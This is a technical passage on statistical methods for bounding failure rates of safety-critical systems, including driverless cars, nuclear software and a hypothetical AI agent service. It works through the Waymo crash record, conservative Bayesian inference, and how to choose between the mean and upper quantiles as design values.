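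Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

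These are minimum figures, because they assume no failures at all, and they show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence. The same 100 cars would take around 500 years to drive that far. If the improvement were only 5%, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles. Detecting a smaller difference requires more deaths, and safer cars have fewer deaths per mile.

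Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, the US road death rate, has risen since 2013. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put it at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which lowers the required distance from 275 million miles to 250 million.

Some industries need far lower rates. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives thresholds of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft. To show that it meets its threshold, a robot would need to handle 30,000 items without a failure, which takes three and a half days at one item every ten seconds. An aircraft type would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a thousand planes flying day and night about 340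 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that some systems have to be so reliable that failure-free testing alone could never provide enough confidence in a feasible time, according to a summary in a 2020 study by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues. It may still be possible to build such systems, but their builders can't prove how reliable they are just by running them. Any claim stronger than testing can support needs other evidence, such as the quality of the design or verification of a simple safety mechanism.

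Under the predictive formula with a uniform prior, a system that has completed any number of tasks without an incident has only about an even chance of completing the same number again without one. The agent service would need 190 million tasks without an incident before we could be 95% sure that next year's 10 million tasks would have none. With a Jeffreys prior, it would still need about 93 million.

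### What the largest driverless record supports

Waymo's taxis in several US cities had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, enough to test some of these claims. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The 95% intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo's own do.

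| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |

These intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the multiplier for three crashes is 8.77 instead of 7.75. Even at the top of its interval, Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death is about 15% of the human rate. The count of three may be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports for this outcome and classes a crash as unknown until it gets the report. Even if the true count were 10, the upper limit would be about a third of the human rate.

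Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, since it had none in any of them, but the three records are not equally strong evidence. In Los Angeles, with 67 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, with 21 million miles, the bound is 0.14 against a human rate of 0.17, which is only just low enough to support the claim that Waymo's rate is lower. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no such crashes over the Atlanta mileage.

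The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives some independent support for the overall result. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, its researchers found 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval for a count of 64 runs from 49 to 82, which corresponds to a reduction of about 59% to 75%. That range leaves out the uncertainty about which crashes a person would have reported. The researchers had to judge this from the crash descriptions, and across all companies they kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered.

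Waymo's record supports the claim that its fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers where it operates. The comparison covers only surface streets in a few cities with little snow. It also pools several versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one. It doesn't extend to other companies, because Waymo is the only one that publishes the miles needed to calculate a rate.

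Waymo's driverless record is still too short to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate is below the national average. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over the fleet's 271.3 million miles. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. Waymo wasn't at fault, but both its comparison and the national death rate include crashes regardless of fault. With no deaths, the record would just support the claim. With one, the upper bound is 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need about 395 million miles in total, with no second death, to bring it down to the national rate.

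Even then the national rate would be a poor benchmark. It includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo advises against using national averages. The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while a fleet's record includes every death in any crash that involved one of its cars. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it doesn't yet have enough miles to find a statistically significant difference. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths plausible, but that inference depends on a stable ratio between the two, just as an estimate of harms from near misses does. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) took a sceptical view in January, and its title is still accurate for deaths.

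### The assumptions behind the bounds

Every bound in this section assumes that:

- the failure rate was constant throughout the record;
- incidents are independent, so one doesn't make another more or less likely;
- the record includes every incident that occurred, or the operator has corrected the bound for those it missed;
- the system, its tasks and its users will be the same in future, if the bound is to apply to next year.

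The calculation is worth doing even before the operator has checked these assumptions, a step covered in a later section. One of Zhao's co-authors recommends asking whether the evidence would support a claim under the best possible conditions, with nothing changing, because this reveals how overoptimistic the claim is (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list). For the agent service, 200,000 clean tasks can't support a claim of fewer than 150 expected incidents next year at 95% confidence, even if all four assumptions hold. To justify a lower figure now, the operator needs evidence from outside the log.

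## Adding earlier evidence without a guessed prior

An operator usually knows more about its system than the incident log contains. The agent company may have verified the permission check that blocks deletions, run the agent in simulation and watched earlier versions at work. Bayes' theorem can combine this knowledge with the 200,000 clean tasks, but it needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Nobody can justify all of those probabilities, and the choice of them can change the expected number of incidents tenfold, as it did with the three ordinary priors.

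*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only one or two statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion after the data arrive, so any other prior that fits would give an answer at least as favourable.

### Deriving the worst case

Suppose the assessor has prior confidence *t* that the failure rate is at most *e*. After *n* tasks without an incident, the operator wants to claim that the rate is at most *b*, where *b* is larger than *e*. The worst prior must put probability *t* somewhere at or below *e* and the remaining 1 − *t* somewhere above it.

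Start with the remainder. Any of it placed between *e* and *b* would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above *b*. A system with a very high failure rate would almost certainly have had an incident by now, so the doubt that best survives a clean log sits just above *b*. For the favourable share *t*, the worst place is *e* itself, because that is the rate in the allowed range least likely to produce a clean log. Two points are left, and Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in *b*:

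*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the statement gives a lower figure.

For the agent service, take *t* = 0.9, *e* = 1 in a million and *b* = 1 in 100,000. An agent at the lower rate has an 81.9% chance of completing 200,000 tasks without an incident, and one at the higher rate has a 13.5% chance. The confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.819 divided by (0.9 × 0.819 + 0.1 × 0.135), which is 98.2%. The log alone gives 86.5% confidence in the same claim. The table shows how much the confidence depends on the prior statement.

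| Prior confidence in at most 1 per million | Confidence in at most 10 per million | 95% upper bound per million | Incidents the bound allows in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.2% | 4.7 | 47 |
| 50% | 85.8% | 15.7 | 157 |
| 10% | 40% | 26.7 | 267 |
| None stated (log alone) | 86.5% | 15.0 | 150 |

With a strong prior statement, the operator can cut its upper bound from 150 incidents to 47. An even-odds statement does not lower the bound, and a weak one gives a higher bound than the rule of three. The bound in the 10% row is higher because an assessor who gives the agent only a one-in-ten chance of meeting its design goal is expressing considerable doubt, which the rule of three does not account for.

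The method also can't support a claim stronger than the prior statement. If the operator has said nothing about rates below 1 per million, the worst prior puts no probability on those rates, so no clean log, however long, can justify claiming fewer than 10 expected incidents next year.

### Road testing

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the driverless car problem. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. If the manufacturer is 90% confident before any road testing that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

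They suggest that such confidence could come from a safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that only stops the car. Engineers can verify something that simple by conventional methods. The savings therefore depend on how the car is built, and a manufacturer that relies entirely on a learned driving system has much less to put into *t*.

If the prior statement allows failure rates down to zero, a single failure reduces confidence to zero, and no later record can restore it. This is because the worst prior puts the whole favourable share at a rate of zero, which any failure rules out. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state a floor, the lowest failure rate the system could have. For cars, Zhao and colleagues use one death in 10¹⁵ miles, reasoning that tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

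Suppose the agent's operator sets a floor of 1 in 10 million on the incident rate and then records one incident in 200,000 tasks. The operator's confidence that the true rate is at most 10 per million falls from 98.2% to 39%. The operator would need about 341,000 further tasks without an incident to get back to 95%, whereas with no incident at all it would have reached 95% after 83,000 tasks. With a lower floor of 1 in 100 million, confidence falls to 6%, because an incident is more surprising when the agent might have been closer to perfect.

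### Why a small doubt dominates the expected rate

So far the question has been how confident the operator can be in a bound. The expected failure rate responds to doubt in a different way. Suppose an assessor puts 90% on a rate of 1 in 10 million and 10% on a rate of 1 in 100. The expected rate is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. The favourable 90% contributes less than a ten-thousandth of this total. Making the good case ten times better would leave the expected rate almost unchanged, while halving the doubt would halve it.

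If the assessor can't say how high the failure rate would be if the claim is wrong, the worst prior puts all the doubt on a system that fails every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show that with doubt *x* about a claimed rate *y*, the expected rate can be as high as *x* + *y* − *xy*. They were responding to safety arguments in which an engineer who is 99% confident of a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 adds a margin and treats 1 in 1,000 as certain. By the formula, the expected rate could be about 1 in 100, ten times the engineer's figure. To justify 1 in 1,000 this way, the engineer's doubt would have to be below 0.1%.

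The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, seems to have involved reasoning of this kind in the early 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. After reviewing the rest of the plant, regulators accepted 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had said how confident the assessor was in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. Later testing supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

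A log with no incidents quickly makes very high failure rates implausible. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks has practically no chance of completing 200,000 without an incident. After such a log, the remaining doubt raises the expected rate most if it concerns a rate low enough to still be plausible but high enough to matter later. For the agent service, suppose we are 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 per million and state nothing else. The prior that gives the highest expected rate then puts the other 10% at 6.2 per million. The expected rate after the log is 1.2 per million, or an expected 12 incidents next year.

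Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing one quantity's worst-case prior for another, and this prior shows why. Both of its points, 1 and 6.2, lie below 10, so it would give 100% confidence that the rate is at most 10 per million, when the correct worst case is 98.2%. Similarly, calculating the expected count with the worst-case prior for the bound gives 11.6 incidents instead of 12.0. Any such error is optimistic, because no prior that fits the statement can give a worse result than the worst case.

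### Letting each clean period license the next

Companies often start a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast this expansion can be. They bound the chance of a mishap over a limited amount of future operation, rather than the failure rate. The *confidence horizon* is how much further the system can run before that chance exceeds an accepted limit.

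The simplest case is an assessor who puts probability *p* on a failure rate of zero, or one so low that it won't matter in the system's lifetime, and says nothing about the rest. After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates *x*, of

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)ⁿ]

For rare incidents, this minimum depends almost entirely on the ratio of *m* to *n*, so the horizon is a fixed multiple of the clean record. With *p* = 0.9, a system has at least a 97.4% chance of repeating its clean record, compared with roughly 50% under a uniform prior. If the accepted risk is 5% per stage, the horizon is 3.1 times the record. An agent with 200,000 clean tasks could then run 625,000 more. If each stage stayed clean, the next two could be 2.6 million tasks and more than 10 million. With *p* = 0.5, each stage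 could add only a fifth to the record, so the first would be about 40,000 tasks.

The horizon is a number of tasks, so it can be short in calendar time. At the pace planned for next year, the agent would use up its 625,000 tasks in 23 days. Bishop and colleagues show that the horizon in months lengthens more slowly for a growing fleet than for one of constant size, and they propose controlling the fleet's growth to keep the risk within the limit.

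Customers still bear the risk of each stage. The chance of at least one incident over the whole expansion to 10 million further tasks could be as high as 9%, even though the risk in any single stage is at most 5%. Staging lets the operator stop after an incident in the first stage, before committing to the larger ones.

For a complex AI agent, the starting statement is hard to justify. A 90% chance that the failure rate is practically zero is a much stronger claim than a 90% chance that it is at most 1 in a million, and the weaker claim doesn't permit this kind of growth. An agent that fails once in a million tasks on average has a 95% chance of completing only about 51,000 without an incident, so under the weaker claim the horizon could never exceed about 51,000 tasks, however long the clean record became. A permission check with a few hundred lines of code might plausibly be free of faults,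 but that claim seems hard to defend for a large language model. The operator could instead decide how many incidents to tolerate in each stage. Salako and Muhammad (2025) set out that version of the problem, which limits future failures instead of requiring none, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

Salako and Muhammad's main result is a general formula for the worst-case chance of future operation without failure, given any number of statements about the prior and any number of past failures. They use it to measure how much a conventional prior adds without anyone noticing. To claim a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly, an assessor with a uniform prior needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. When Salako and Muhammad kept only what that prior implies about two failure rates, 1 in a million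 and 1 in 10,000, and took the worst case for everything else, the requirement rose to 46,861. Both calculations agree on what the prior implies about those two rates, so the tenfold difference comes from the other details that the uniform prior filled in. As an assessor adds more statements about the prior, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

### Carrying evidence across a change

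All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but the agent company will probably replace the underlying model several times before it reaches 10 million tasks. Discarding the log after every update would waste evidence, and keeping all of it would assume that no update makes the system worse. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the earlier evidence partial weight if the assessor can state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one.

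In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to claim that it is as safe as a human driver there. The company then moves it to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs another 19 million miles in the second city, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million. The 170 million is larger than the original 69 million because the 90% statement about the design goal applied only to the first city.

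This kind of assumption can have a strange effect. Suppose the earlier 90% statement applies to the agent's old version, and the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse. The worst prior then consists of three cases, and the table shows their probabilities before the new version has run any tasks.

| Failure rates | Before any data | After 200,000 clean tasks on the old version | After 2 million |
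|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions at 1 per million | 85% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Both just above 10 per million | 10% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Old version near zero, new version just above 10 per million | 5% | 6.6% | 30.3% |

Only the first case supports the claim that the new version's rate is at most 10 per million. Confidence in that claim rises from 85% to 91.6% after 200,000 clean tasks by the old version, but falls to 69.7% after 2 million. It falls because a very long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and the assessor has not ruled out that a bad version would follow an almost perfect one.

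Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be, say, 95% confident that the new version is no worse *whatever the old version's failure rate turns out to be*. More clean tasks on the old version then always help. As that record grows, confidence in the new version approaches the value given by the single-system formula with 95% in place of *t*. This limit is 95% before the new version has run any tasks and 96.8% after it has run 50,000 clean tasks.

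Whether an operator can make the stronger assumption depends on what it changed in the system. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, so that the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. The remaining 5% covers mistakes in the design or the analysis. A new permission check on the same agent fits this description fairly well. A newly trained model doesn't, because it may fail on tasks the old one handled correctly. Better average test scores show only that new models tend to be safer than old ones, which is the weaker assumption.

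The operator can't justify the stronger assumption with a record of steady improvement either. Zhao and colleagues looked at the falling rate at which human drivers had to take over from test cars. They argue that a downward trend over many updates doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement. If that update made the car more dangerous, a forecast based on the trend would not change until the next failure.

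The environment can change while the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive through a summer in the same city. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and on this basis they are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Beyond some point, more winter driving adds almost nothing. The agent's operator might use the same approach when it offers an existing agent to a new group of customers, if it can show that their tasks are no riskier.

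### Where the first statement comes from

The obvious objection is that the assessor still has to supply *t* and *e*, and that a *t* of 90% is as much a guess as a full prior. In the table for the agent service, changing *t* from 90% to 50% more than triples the upper bound, although the evidence from the log is the same. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which assesses ways to reduce road testing for automated driving, concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify a reduction, which has to be based on real prior knowledge.

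Defenders of the method accept that the statement is a judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get even one or two such statements from experts. But a reviewer can challenge one number more easily than a whole prior distribution, and can ask what evidence supports it.

Some of that evidence can come from a track record. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats a development process as a source of systems, some good and some not, and uses the record of earlier systems to judge the next. If eight earlier agents from the same team had all met the target, a simple estimate, (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), would give the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it, but that estimate itself assumes a uniform prior. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the team's agents meet the target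 would require all of the first 29 to meet it. If the target were a failure rate of 1 in a million, the operator would also need 3 million tasks without a failure from each agent to know that it had met the target. Few AI companies have records this extensive, and a new generation of models may not be comparable with the last.

An assessor can also avoid defending an exact figure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends interviewing experts in a structured way, then checking whether the conclusion changes across the range of defensible values. For the agent service, 95% confidence in at most 10 per million requires a *t* of only 76%. Reviewers then have to agree only that the evidence justifies at least 76%, so one who would say 80% and another who would say 95% can both accept the claim.

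Salako and Muhammad argue that an assessor can use a worst-case prior without believing it. This is their answer to a different complaint, that such priors are absurd because nobody believes a failure rate must be exactly 1 or just over 10 per million. The two-point prior represents the views of the most sceptical person who could still agree with the stated evidence. If that person would accept the claim, so should anyone else who agrees with the same statement of the evidence and the same statistical model.

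The guarantee doesn't cover evidence that the assessor leaves out. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Distinguishing between these two types of failure makes no difference if neither has occurred. After one failure, an analysis that treats them as the same can be far too optimistic. In one case, accounting for the type of failure increased the number of further failure-free decisions needed to restore confidence about a thousandfold. In another, no number of failure-free decisions could restore it. An operator that records only whether an incident occurred could make the same error, so it should also record the type of each incident.

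The statement itself may also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that an assessment made before operation can be far off, even after thorough and costly checks. An assessor who claims 99% for a new AI agent implies that such misjudgements occur in at most one in a hundred assessments of this kind. Unless the agent has a simple, separately verified safeguard, even 90% is hard to defend, and the operator should keep the bound of 150 incidents until it can justify a lower one.

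## Choosing the mean or an upper quantile

If the operator of the agent service keeps a uniform prior, its 200,000 clean tasks give a mean of 50 incidents next year and a 95% upper bound of 150. The operator needs one number, the *design value*, to decide how much money to set aside for compensation, how many engineers to keep on call, or whether to expand. The best choice depends mostly on how harmful an overestimate or an underestimate would be.

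| Design value | What it is | What it assumes | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle value | Errors in either direction cost the same per unit | A modest sample, since extreme values hardly affect it |
| Mean | The average, weighted by probability | Losses add up over many independent cases, the mean is finite, and the decision-maker is neutral to risk | Enough data, or a good enough model, to cover the rare large values |
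| Upper quantile of a population | For example, the failure rate that 95% of customers stay below | The members really differ, and the sample represents them | Precise measurements of many members |
| Upper bound on a parameter | For example, the 95% upper bound on one agent's failure rate | One true value exists, and the statistical model is right | As little as a clean log |
| Tolerance bound | An upper confidence bound on a quantile of a population | Random sampling and, for small samples, a known shape of distribution | At least 59 observations for the 95th percentile, or fewer with an assumed distribution |
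| Expected shortfall | The mean of the worst cases, such as the worst 5% | The tail has a finite mean | Many observations in the tail, or a trusted model of it |

Expected shortfall is useful because a 95th percentile stays the same however bad the worst 5% of cases are. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of causing a $10 million loss in a year and otherwise causes none. The 95th percentile of its annual loss is zero, the mean is $400,000, and the expected shortfall for the worst 5% is $8 million. Ten such agents that fail independently have about a one-in-three chance of at least one $10 million loss, yet their 95th percentiles add up to zero.

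### When the mean is enough

A decision-maker is risk-neutral if it considers a 5% chance of losing $1 million exactly as bad as a certain loss of $50,000. If it also faces many independent cases whose losses add up, and the mean loss is finite, it can plan for the mean and expect the total to be close to what it planned for. Some growth forecasts and some distributions of severe losses have no finite mean, as later sections explain.

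The agent service's 10 million tasks all run at the same unknown failure rate, so they don't amount to many independent cases. An insurer covering 100 such services, each with 200,000 clean tasks and its own unrelated failure rate, would expect 5,000 incidents in total. The 95th percentile of that total would be about 5,900, or 59 per service, whereas a single service has to plan for about 150 to get the same protection. The insurer loses most of this advantage if all 100 services run on the same language model and share its faults.

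Using the mean can be safer than using an upper quantile, even when people's health is at stake. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), a critique of how US agencies regulated cancer risks, describes a person who must be exposed to one of two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people a year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. The mean risk from B is 1 in 20,000, half the risk from A. Someone who compared the worst plausible values would choose A and double their chance of cancer.

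The choice is harder for a whole population. If a million people used A, about 100 would get cancer each year. If they used B, probably nobody would, but 1,000 might. Nichols and Zeckhauser still prefer B, and they are very sceptical that many deaths at once are worse than the same number of separate deaths. Their view seems right for scattered cases of cancer, but less convincing for a company that could survive 100 incidents but not 1,000, or for a harm that would overwhelm the people responding to it. To address such concerns, they would give the worst outcomes more weight in the decision and leave the probability estimates unchanged.

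### How US nuclear regulators use means

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, compares means with its limits. Its *Regulatory Guide 1.174* covers plant owners who want to change the requirements that their licence rests on. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage:

- The NRC will consider an increase below 1 in a million per reactor year even if the owner hasn't calculated the plant's total core damage frequency.
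- It will consider an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the total is below 1 in 10,000.
- It would not normally consider a larger increase.

The owner gets the mean by giving each uncertain input a probability distribution and carrying these distributions through the whole calculation. The mean already reflects uncertainty about the inputs, since possible high values raise it.

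An assessor can also add means, which is a practical advantage. The NRC guide relies on this to combine the risks from fires, floods and earthquakes. Upper bounds don't add in this way. If a company ran two unrelated agents, each with 200,000 incident-free tasks so far and 10 million planned, their separate 95% bounds would add up to 300 incidents. With uniform priors, the 95% bound on the combined expected number of incidents is 237.

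Multiplying mean failure probabilities can underestimate the risk. Suppose an accident happens only if two valves of the same type both fail, and each fails with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of both failing is *p*², and the mean of *p*² is larger than the square of the mean of *p*. If *p* is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of *p*² is 2.7 times the square of the mean. The NRC therefore expects the calculation to use the same sampled value for both valves, unless the owner can show that this makes no difference to the decision. An agent service has the same problem if two of its safety checks rely on one language model with an unknown error rate.

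The mean is only one part of the NRC's assessment. According to the guide, means deal adequately with uncertain parameters, but doubts about the model, or about hazards left out of it, can't be treated as formally. The owner must show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't change the conclusion. The plant must also keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection, whatever the calculated mean. An AI company that cited the NRC's use of means but had none of these other protections would be adopting only the least cautious part of the NRC's approach.

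### When one error costs more than the other

Suppose the operator of the agent service must pay in advance for capacity to handle a certain number of incidents. Each unit of capacity it doesn't use wastes $1,000. Each incident beyond its capacity costs an extra $19,000, because the operator has to hire emergency help and customers wait longer for their data.

The operator can find the best capacity by asking whether one more unit is worth buying. Let *F* be the probability that the existing capacity will be enough. The extra unit is then wasted with probability *F*, and it saves *c* times as much as it costs with probability 1 − *F*, where *c* is 19 here. The operator should keep adding capacity until the expected waste equals the expected saving:

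*F* = *c*(1 − *F*), so *F* = *c*/(*c* + 1)

With *c* = 19, *F* is 19/20, so the best design value is the 95th percentile. The table applies the formula to next year's number of incidents, using the predictive distribution with a uniform prior.

| Cost of under-protection relative to over-protection, per unit | Best quantile | Incidents to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile | 35 |
| 3 | 75th percentile | 70 |
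| 19 | 95th percentile | 151 |
| 99 | 99th percentile | 232 |

An operator that plans for the mean of 50 incidents is planning for roughly the 64th percentile of this distribution. It is treating a shortfall of one incident as about 1.7 times as bad as one unit of excess capacity. If it thinks the ratio is closer to 19, it should plan for three times as many incidents.

In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), a reply to critics of cautious risk assessment, Finkel also interprets choosing the 95th percentile as a judgement that an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate. He argues that the 95th percentile is therefore no more biased than a "best estimate". Choosing the median also involves a value judgement, that the two errors are equally bad, and few people would accept that for a carcinogen.

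The mean is best when the loss rises with the *square* of the error and is the same in both directions. Finkel also recommends the mean when larger errors cause larger losses, using the example of a newsboy deciding how many papers to order. But if the newsboy's losses rise in proportion to the size of the error, his best order is a quantile, by the argument above.

The formula assumes a constant cost per unit. If the fiftieth excess incident does more damage than the first, perhaps because customers start to leave, the best design value is higher than the formula gives. The operator may also find *c* hard to estimate, but it can ask the people who would bear the cost what ratio they consider reasonable. That is easier to discuss than whether an estimate "feels conservative enough".

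Besides the cost ratio, differences in failure rates between customers can be a reason to choose an upper quantile. Planning for the mean limits the total number of incidents but may leave a few customers with a very high risk. An operator that promises every customer a minimum level of safety has to look at the upper end of the distribution across customers.

### How far apart the mean and the quantile are

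For a lognormal distribution with a median of 1, the mean is exp(σ²/2) and the 95th percentile is exp(1.645σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The second column of the table expresses σ as a factor. A factor of 7, for example, means that 95% of the distribution lies between one-seventh and seven times the median.

| σ | Uncertainty in either direction | Mean | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean of the worst 5% |
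|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Factor of 2.7 | 1.13 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 1 | Factor of 7 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Factor of 50 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 27 | 94 |
| 3.29 | Factor of 630 | 224 | 9.2 | 224 | 4,300 |
| 4 | Factor of 2,500 | 2,980 | 15 | 720 | 59,000 |

As a lognormal distribution widens, its mean eventually exceeds any fixed quantile. The mean passes the 75th percentile when σ is 1.35 and the 95th when σ is 3.29. Above 3.29, using the mean is more cautious than using the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile is never more than 3.9 times the mean.

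Measurements of real hazards often have wide distributions. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, by Finkel, reports that the mean level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre in a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. That mean was near the 80th percentile. Finkel also describes a preliminary study suggesting that 5% of people are about 25 times as susceptible to cancer as a typical person. That corresponds to a σ of about 2, with the mean at the 84th percentile.

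For a single well-studied quantity, the 95th percentile is normally the more cautious choice. The trajectory framework in an earlier section abstains when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. A lognormal quantity at that limit has a σ of about 1.2, and its 95th percentile is about three and a half times its mean. The mean exceeds the 95th percentile only when the assessor is extremely uncertain, or when a calculation multiplies several very uncertain inputs. In those cases the mean depends almost entirely on the far tail, where there may be no data. An assessor with a σ of 4 should probably question the lognormal model before relying on a mean of 2,980.

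### The price of a small sample

So far we have assumed that the distribution is known. Usually the operator has to estimate it, and a quantile estimated from a few observations can easily be too low. A tolerance bound accounts for this estimation error.

Suppose the operator has timed how long it took to restore customers' data after minor incidents, and wants an upper bound on the 95th percentile of that time. Each observation has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile. The chance that all *n* observations fall below it is 0.95ⁿ. For the largest observation to be a 95% confidence bound, this chance must be no more than 5%:

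0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4

The operator therefore needs 59 observations. They must be independent and come from the population of interest, but the operator doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the distribution. The calculation is the same as for the rule of three, with a 5% chance of exceeding the quantile in place of the failure rate. The largest of 11 observations is enough to bound the 75th percentile, but bounding the 99th takes 299 observations. An operator that doesn't want to depend on a single extreme value can use the second largest of 93 observations as its bound on the 95th percentile.

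In a sample of fewer than 59, even the largest observation can't serve as a 95% bound on the 95th percentile unless the operator assumes a distribution. An operator that assumes a lognormal can calculate the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms and add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. The multiple would be 1.645 with unlimited data, and it rises steeply as the sample shrinks. The table assumes that the sample has a median of 1 and a σ of 1.

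| Observations | Multiple of the standard deviation | 95% bound on the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 67 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 18 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 11 |
| 60 | 2.02 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 5.2 |

Extra observations lower the bound most when there are few to begin with. Going from 5 observations to 20 cuts the bound by a factor of six, while going from 20 to 100 cuts it by less than half.

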